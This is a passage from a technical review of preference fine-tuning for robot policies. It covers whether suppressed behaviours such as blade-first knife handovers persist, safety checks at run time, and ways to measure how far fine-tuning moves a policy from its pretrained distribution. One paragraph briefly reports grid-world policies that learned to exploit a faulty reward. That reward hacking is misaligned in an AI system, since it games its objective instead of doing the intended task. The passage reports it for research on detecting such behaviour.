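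The rest came from small shifts across nearly all the units. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxic language and the others moved it closer, for a net reduction in toxicity. Copying only the shifts that reduced toxicity reproduced most or all of DPO's effect in each model. As in the earlier study, the vectors $v_i$ stayed almost the same. Yang and colleagues therefore corrected the account of how DPO avoids toxic output, but their measurements still suggest that the pretrained units remain in place. The effect is hard to inspect because it is spread across so many units that examining a small group of them cannot establish whether the change will last.

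Preference training may also change something other than the behaviour it was meant to change. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) traced the training of a small Gemma model through interpretable features, and found that training reduced the preference loss mostly by changing style and presentation rather than concepts such as honesty. Similarly, if the handle-first rollouts in the comparisons were also slower, a robot might learn to move slowly and still offer the blade.

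These results are strong evidence that a behaviour can become rare while the network changes very little. They do not prove that the unwanted behaviour could return, because the network may use the same features for other purposes. A language model has to represent insults in order to recognise them, and a robot that never offers a blade still has to detect when someone else does. Whether a behaviour survives depends on what the policy does in changed situations, so inspecting its features is not enough to tell.

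### Filtering, editing and checks at run time

The most direct alternative is to delete the unwanted demonstrations and train a new policy. In the simulated tasks, this left between 0% and 2.5% of rollouts in an unwanted mode. On Push-Wall, however, MoRE had a slightly higher success rate (80.7% against 78%). Filtering also requires the original data and a full training run for each choice of acceptable modes, and it loses anything the policy could have learned about the rest of the task from the deleted demonstrations.

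Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 recorded handovers are blade-first and the filter misses 2% of them. Eight would remain among the 608 demonstrations left after filtering, and a policy that copied the proportions exactly would offer the blade 1.3% of the time. That is about the same as the 1.2% that preference fine-tuning reaches with a reward gap of $4\beta$.

A policy can also learn a mode from demonstrations of another task. *MoMo*, a method for controlling how a robot moves, transferred a requested motion mode to tasks that demonstrators had shown in only one mode. If a policy can transfer modes between tasks, removing every blade-first knife handover from the data may not prevent the behaviour while demonstrations of passing scissors blade-first remain. For a VLA such as π0.5, developers would have to check the large pretraining set as well as their own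 recordings.

Editing the weights avoids retraining and may not need the original demonstrations. Wang and colleagues edited a Push-T policy using 100 of its own labelled rollouts. After the edit, 12% of rollouts failed, and all the successful ones finished in the wanted mode. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also favours editing over steering, arguing that a correction stored in the weights persists without repeated intervention. However, such a correction can weaken when the weights change again, as the results after quantisation show.

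An edit can also make a robot safer by making it worse at its tasks. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted examples, Ranjan and Polyzou reduced unsafe behaviour to 5%, but the robot completed only 40% of its tasks. Their own method also reduced unsafe behaviour to 5%, and the robot completed 78% of its tasks. This method edits the image encoder, the language model and the layers that connect them. When they edited only one of these parts, between 8% and 15% of the behaviour remained unsafe, which suggests that no single part of the network held the unwanted behaviour.

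Steering at run time corrects the policy as it acts, without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues tested DynaGuide, which uses a second model to guide each denoising step towards the desired outcome. It worked well on Push-Wall but had almost no effect on Push-T or the walking robot. It also took 8.47 times as long to choose an action, so a policy that normally needs 50 milliseconds would need about 0.4 seconds, which is slow for a robot reaching towards a person.

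A simpler check only has to detect danger and stop the robot. For example, it could halt the arm whenever the blade points at someone. Such a check protects people whether the blade-first mode is gone, rare or latent, because it responds to the movement itself. If the policy offers the blade in 1% of handovers and the check catches 95% of these, a person is offered the blade in about one handover in 2,000. This assumes that the policy and the check fail independently. A learned check may fail in the same unfamiliar situations that bring a suppressed mode back, so developers would have to test it in those situations too.

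## Measuring departure from the pretrained distribution

Fine-tuning can move a policy away from its reference by removing modes or adding them. Most measures reduce this movement to a single number, which can be large even if no new mode has appeared and close to zero even if one has.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm can reach round an obstacle by four routes. Developers run the reference policy 1,000 times from one starting position, and it takes each route 250 times. They then fine-tune it in two different ways and run each new policy 1,000 times:

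| Route | Reference | Narrowed policy | Extended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 940 | 243 |
| Second | 250 | 50 | 243 |
| Third | 250 | 10 | 242 |
| Fourth | 250 | 0 | 242 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 30 |

For the narrowed policy, the KL divergence between routes is

$$0.94 \log \frac{0.94}{0.25} + 0.05 \log \frac{0.05}{0.25} + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.25} \approx 1.13 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its rollouts over the routes. It falls from 1.39 to 0.25. Both changes are large, yet the narrowed policy takes only routes that the reference policy also took.

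The extended policy takes a fifth route that never appears in the pretrained policy's rollouts. A naive calculation therefore gives an infinite KL divergence, because it divides by that route's count of zero. But the pretrained policy might still take the route at a low rate. If a behaviour has probability $p$, then $n$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if a behaviour never appears in $n$ rollouts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is 2% for 150 rollouts and 0.3% for 1,000.

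KL divergence weights each behaviour by its probability after fine-tuning, so a new behaviour at 3% adds little unless its earlier probability was extremely small. If the reference policy took the fifth route 0.3% of the time, the extended policy's KL divergence is only 0.04 nats. If the earlier rate was one in a million, the divergence is 0.28 nats. The same counts are therefore consistent with any divergence from 0.04 nats to infinity, but the divergence exceeds the 1.13 nats of the policy that added no new behaviour only if the earlier rate was below about one in $2 \times 10^{18}$.

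The counts show that the fifth route became more common, but not whether fine-tuning created it or made a rare route more common. If its rate had stayed the same, each of the 30 sightings would have been equally likely to come from either set of 1,000 rollouts, and the chance of all 30 coming from the second set would have been about one in a billion.

When rollouts begin from many positions, the rule of three bounds only the average rate across them. If the fifth route is possible from only 1% of the starting positions, about 10 of 1,000 rollouts will start from one of them. Even if none of those 10 takes the route, its rate from those positions could still be as high as 26%.

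### KL divergence from log-ratios

Developers can also calculate KL divergence without sorting rollouts into modes, if both policies give a probability for every action. They run the fine-tuned policy, record $\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)$ at each step, sum these log-ratios over each trajectory and average the sums. The result is never smaller than the true KL divergence between the distributions over modes, because it also includes differences within a mode. A policy that takes the same four routes equally often but moves a little more slowly could have a large divergence on this measure.

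*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that the average log-ratio is correct in the long run but noisy in small samples. It can even be negative, although the true divergence cannot. For example, policy A from the first section offers the knife handle-first in 95% of rollouts and blade-first in 4.9%, compared with 60% and 39.9% for its reference policy. The log-ratio is $\log(0.95/0.6)$, or 0.46, for a handle-first rollout and $\log(0.049/0.399)$, or −2.10, for a blade-first one. If one rollout in a batch of five is blade-first and the other four are handle-first, the estimate is −0.05, while the true value is 0.33. A batch of five has a 22% chance of containing at least one blade-first rollout.

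A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds a correction to each log-ratio:

$$\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} - 1$$

This estimator is never negative, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. It is also too low when a mode has disappeared, because the correction averages to zero only if the fine-tuned policy can still produce every behaviour the reference policy produces. The narrowed policy has lost the fourth route, which made up a quarter of the reference policy's rollouts, so the correction averages −0.25 and the estimate is 0.88 nats instead of 1.13.

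Amini and colleagues propose a better method for models that choose among a fixed set of options. They sample a sequence, but at each step they calculate the exact KL divergence over every next token instead of using only the sampled one. The resulting estimate is correct on average, is never negative, and varies no more than the sampled-token estimate. They tested the method on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The same calculation would work for policies that divide actions into buckets, such as OpenVLA.

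KL divergence is more useful for predicting how much a model has forgotten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which language models learned a new task and were then retested on older ones. The KL divergence on the new task's inputs accounted for 96% of the variation in how much they forgot. If this holds for robots, developers could estimate the damage to other skills without testing each one.

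### Likelihood estimates for diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies do not directly give the probability of a finished action. *FlowRL* (2026) lists several approximations of this probability used in reinforcement learning, and each can also measure how far fine-tuning has moved a policy from its pretrained distribution.

The cheapest is the denoising bound that some versions of DPO use, also called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals the true log-probability minus a gap that is never negative:

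$$\text{ELBO}(a \mid o) = \log \pi(a \mid o) - \text{gap}(a, o)$$

*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) replaces the log-ratio of two policies with the difference between their bounds, and *RoboFFT* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies. The difference is accurate only if the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is about the same size for both policies. Suppose a blade-first motion is equally likely before and after fine-tuning, but its gap grows from 0 to 3 nats. The motion would then look about 20 times rarer after fine-tuning than it is.

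Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiPOD* that good pretraining keeps the gap small, but that reinforcement learning on the bound is likely to widen it. An update meant to make a bad action less likely can lower the bound by making the network a worse denoiser, without making the action any rarer. The measure is therefore least reliable after heavy fine-tuning, when developers most need it. Jiang and colleagues keep the gap small by also training the policy to denoise its own recent actions, which made training more stable for language models and simulated robots.

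The bound is also an average over noise levels and random noise vectors. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares estimates from a single noise level with estimates from all of them. Using a single level takes less compute but gives a noisier estimate. Testing both policies with the same noise vectors removes some of the random difference between their estimates.

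A second approach calculates the probability density by running the policy backwards. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a flow policy with velocity $v$:

$$\log \pi(a \mid o) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(a_u; o, u)\, du$$

Here $z$ is the noise that leads to action $a$, $p_0$ is the density of the noise, and $a_u$ is the partly formed action at time $u$. The integral adds up how much the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. The earlier policy, which turns noise $z$ into a wrist angle of $5z$ degrees, spreads points by a factor of five, so the integral is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. The log-density is about −4.5 at 10 degrees and −74.5 at 60 degrees, a difference too large to measure by sampling.

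A diffusion policy has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow equation, which allows the same calculation. The two produce the same distribution of actions only if the network predicts the noise perfectly. The formula also assumes continuous motion from noise to action, while a robot may use only a few large steps, so the calculated density may not exactly match the density of the robot's actions. The calculation requires far more computation than the bound.

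The third approach adds up the KL divergence at every denoising step, as *DPOK* (2023) did for image generators. According to *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between finished outputs. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that such penalties also count changes to the denoising process that leave the output the same.

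The divergence between outputs and the divergence along the path can differ greatly, as an extreme example shows. Suppose that halfway through denoising, half of all actions lean left and half lean right under both policies. The reference policy keeps to that side 99% of the time, and the fine-tuned policy switches to the other side 99% of the time. Both go left in half of their rollouts, so the divergence between outputs is zero, but the divergence along the path is 4.5 nats.

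Noise steering causes the opposite error. It leaves the network unchanged, so every denoising step has a divergence of zero even when the robot behaves quite differently. Detecting the change also requires measuring the divergence between the steered noise and ordinary random noise.

### Distance in actions and distance in visited states

All these likelihood measures compare actions, but people usually care about the results. Suppose the knife robot turns its wrist a little at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and fine-tuning adds 0.1 degrees to the average turn. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. But after 200 steps the wrist has turned 20 degrees further on average, while the standard deviation of its total turn is only about 7 degrees. The divergence over the whole trajectory is 4 nats, so a study that reports only the average per step can hide a large change.

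A large change in actions can also have no effect on the result, as when an arm with spare joints raises its elbow without changing the knife's path. Longhini and colleagues therefore measure variety in visited states, which counts only the differences that appear in the robot's surroundings. In their setup, the noise affects the next state only through the action, so the next state cannot contain more information about the noise than the action does.

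A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on action changes with penalties on occupancy changes. In one simulation of insulin dosing for patients with diabetes, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

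Laidlaw and colleagues scored patient health separately, and scores closer to zero were better. In thousands, the original policy scored −72.6, training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and training with a KL penalty on occupancy gave −48.9, with each penalty at its best strength. The two penalties gave much closer results in a traffic simulation, so how much the choice of penalty matters depends on the task.

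A distance measured over states depends on which features are recorded. If the recorded state includes the hand's position but not the knife's orientation, handle-first and blade-first handovers may look identical. If it includes every joint angle, the raised elbow again counts as a change.

A large distance also does not show whether a change is good or bad. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds, using 1,000 rollouts per policy to estimate the occupancy of an original policy, one that had learned to exploit a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no strength of distance penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first, because it was too far from the original policy compared with the exploiting one.

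### Comparing samples

Two-sample tests compare two sets of rollouts without needing action probabilities. One such test trains a classifier to tell which policy produced a rollout, then measures its accuracy on new rollouts. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test has found no difference between the policies.

In the worked example, the best possible classifier would recognise the narrowed policy's rollouts with 84.5% accuracy, because most of them take the first route. For the extended policy, its accuracy would be only 51.5%, even if the fifth route was completely new. With 2,000 test rollouts, chance typically shifts the accuracy by about 1.1 points, so developers could easily conclude that nothing had changed. A classifier can also reach nearly 100% by detecting a slight difference in speed, even when there is no new route. Developers should therefore look at the rollouts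 it scores as most distinctive as well as its overall accuracy.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a classifier to estimate occupancy distances, since its confidence indicates how much more often one policy visits a state than the other. They favour the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities and subtracts 1. It responds more strongly than KL divergence to behaviour that was very rare before. The chi-squared divergence is 2.5 for the narrowed policy. For the extended policy, it is 0.24 if the fifth route's earlier rate was 0.3%, and about 900 if that rate was one in a million. This sensitivity makes it better at detecting new behaviour but also makes the result depend heavily on a rate that developers can hardly measure.

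Another option is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, and compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are rollouts of one policy, and $y$ and $y'$ are rollouts of the other. If the kernel is 1 for two rollouts on the same route and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is 0.64 for the narrowed policy and 0.001 for the extended one. The squared MMD stays finite when a new route appears, but a rare route barely affects it. A distance-based kernel would give more weight to a fifth route that passed far from the others.

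Simpler measures can miss a difference between policies. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares only the means and covariances of two sets of samples. Suppose one policy steers to −1 or 1 with equal probability to avoid an obstacle at 0, and another draws its steering from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their means and variances are identical, so the Fréchet distance is zero, even though the second policy often hits the obstacle.

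Passaro and colleagues used these measures as penalties when fine-tuning image generators. At the same reward, the images were up to 29% more varied and up to 12% closer to the pretrained distribution than with a penalty on the denoising process. For robot policies, *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) used the Wasserstein distance between occupancy distributions. This is the smallest average distance that the states in one set must be moved to match the other, so it is smaller for a route a centimetre away than for one across the table.

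### Mode entropy and mode coverage

To calculate mode entropy or mode coverage, someone has to list the modes, and a program has to assign each rollout to one of them. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024), which introduced the D3IL tasks, divides the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means a policy uses all modes equally. The narrowed policy would score 0.18. A policy can score 1 even if it always takes the same route from a given starting position, as long as the route varies between positions. The paper therefore also measures conditional entropy, which is calculated separately for each starting position.

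Entropy does not measure success. In Longhini and colleagues' task of having a robot stand a peg upright, the pretrained policy attempted the task from both ends about equally often, with a normalised entropy of 0.97, but succeeded only 14% of the time. It scored zero on their measure of mode coverage, which is the share of modes that a policy completes at least 80% of the time.

Coverage can therefore make fine-tuning appear to add behaviours when it only made existing ones reliable. The pretrained policy for the four-legged robot succeeded less than 80% of the time on every goal, so its coverage was zero. After fine-tuning with residual corrections, it reliably reached 3.67 of the four goals on average. But its entropy was 0.96 before fine-tuning, which means it was already heading for all four.

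Neither measure can detect a behaviour that is missing from the list. If the program must assign every rollout to one of four routes, it will count a fifth route as one of those four. Adding an "other" category and watching the rollouts assigned to it is a simple way to avoid this.

### Mutual information between noise and visited states

The modes in a set of demonstrations are often unknown, so Longhini and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't require a list of them. They freeze the policy and train a steering network that receives a random code, $z$, and sets the policy's noise. A second network predicts the code from the states the robot visits. Its predictions are accurate if different codes produce recognisably different behaviour.

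The measure is a lower limit on the mutual information between the codes and the visited states:

$$I(Z; S) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid s)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the second network gives to the correct code, and $p(z)$ is the code's original probability. With four equally likely codes, the limit is $\log 4$ minus the network's average loss, so it cannot exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

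They validated the measure by training three policies on the simple navigation task, using demonstrations that reached one, two or four goals. The last column gives the value for perfect recognition of equally common modes:

| Goals in the demonstrations | Estimated mutual information | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

The estimates rise with the number of modes, as they should, but fall short of the ideal values. A value of 1.06 corresponds to about 2.9 equally common modes, not four. The test also covers only three policies, in a two-dimensional environment where the modes lead in clearly different directions.

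The steering network may fail to find a mode, which makes the estimate too low. The second network can treat small differences in position as separate modes. In one run with the four-legged robot, two of the four codes led to the same goal. In the navigation task, four codes were too few to preserve all four goals during fine-tuning, although eight or sixteen were enough with residual corrections. More codes also raise the estimate's maximum value, so estimates with different numbers of codes are not directly comparable.

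Mutual information measures variety within one policy, so it cannot show whether that variety is new. A policy could replace all four of its routes with four others and keep the same score. The score also reflects which behaviours a policy can produce more than how often it produces them, because steering can bring out behaviours that ordinary noise rarely does.

### Three tests of novelty

To test whether a behaviour is new, researchers have to look for that behaviour in particular. They can do this in three main ways:

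| Test | If the behaviour appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many samples from the reference policy | The reference policy already had it | It may be rarer than the test can detect |
| Search the reference policy's noise | The pretrained weights can produce it | The search may have failed, or its limits may be too tight |
| Withhold a mode from pretraining, then train on preferences | The policy did not need demonstrations of it | The labels, the samples or the training may have been inadequate |

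Wu and colleagues ran the sampling test on language models. For robots, the closest example is the kitchen task, where Longhini and colleagues' pretrained policy failed in every episode but could still have had a success rate of up to 0.3%. Researchers often compare how many problems two models solve when given $k$ attempts at each. If the trained model's advantage remains at large $k$, this suggests that training broadened what the model can do, but Matrenok and colleagues caution that it does not prove the model found strategies outside its original distribution.

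If both policies give action probabilities, researchers can estimate how often the reference policy shows a behaviour, even when it is too rare to sample. They run the fine-tuned policy, keep the rollouts that show the behaviour, and weight each by its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the fine-tuned policy. If 30 of 1,000 rollouts take the fifth route and their average weight is one in 30,000, the estimated rate before fine-tuning is one in a million. Over long trajectories, a few rollouts can dominate the average, and the estimate misses any version of the route that the fine-tuned policy never takes. It will therefore often be too low. We found no robot study that reports such an estimate.

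Existing noise-steering experiments are only a partial version of the noise search, because researchers looked for noise that earned a reward rather than noise that reproduced a particular new behaviour. A failed search would be more informative if researchers first checked that the same search finds a behaviour the policy is known to show about once in 1,000 rollouts.

They should also report how unusual the noise that produces the behaviour is. A policy that plans four steps of six numbers each starts from 24 random numbers, which usually form a vector about 4.9 units long. Fewer than one in a billion random draws would be longer than 10 units. If a behaviour needs such noise, the pretrained weights can produce it, but the policy almost never will when its noise is sampled at random.

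The withholding test gives researchers the most control. For the four-route robot, they could train one group of policies on all four routes and another on the same number of demonstrations without the fourth route. Each group needs several policies, because a policy can lose one of two equally common modes by chance. Researchers would then run each policy in the second group 3,000 times to check that it probably takes the fourth route less than 0.1% of the time. Finally, they would give both groups the same amount of preference training towards that route.

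The comparisons must come from the policy's own rollouts, because a demonstration of the fourth route would teach the policy that route directly. If no rollout takes the route at first, reviewers can prefer those that come closer to it. Another set of policies should be trained on random labels, to show whether the route appears without a preference for it. If it appears only when reviewers favour it, preference training has produced a behaviour that the policy had no demonstrations of and rarely or never showed before. This would not prove that the route's earlier probability was zero.

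We found no study that has run this test on a robot policy with preferences. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often a behaviour appeared before reinforcement learning, but they used language models in text puzzles. Longhini and colleagues trained policies on one or two goals that would be suitable starting points, but they report fine-tuning only the policy that had learned all four goals. Their rotated goals come close to a withholding test, although they trained with a task reward rather than preferences. Results would be harder to interpret for a VLA, because the model's large pretraining set might contain the withheld behaviour in another task.
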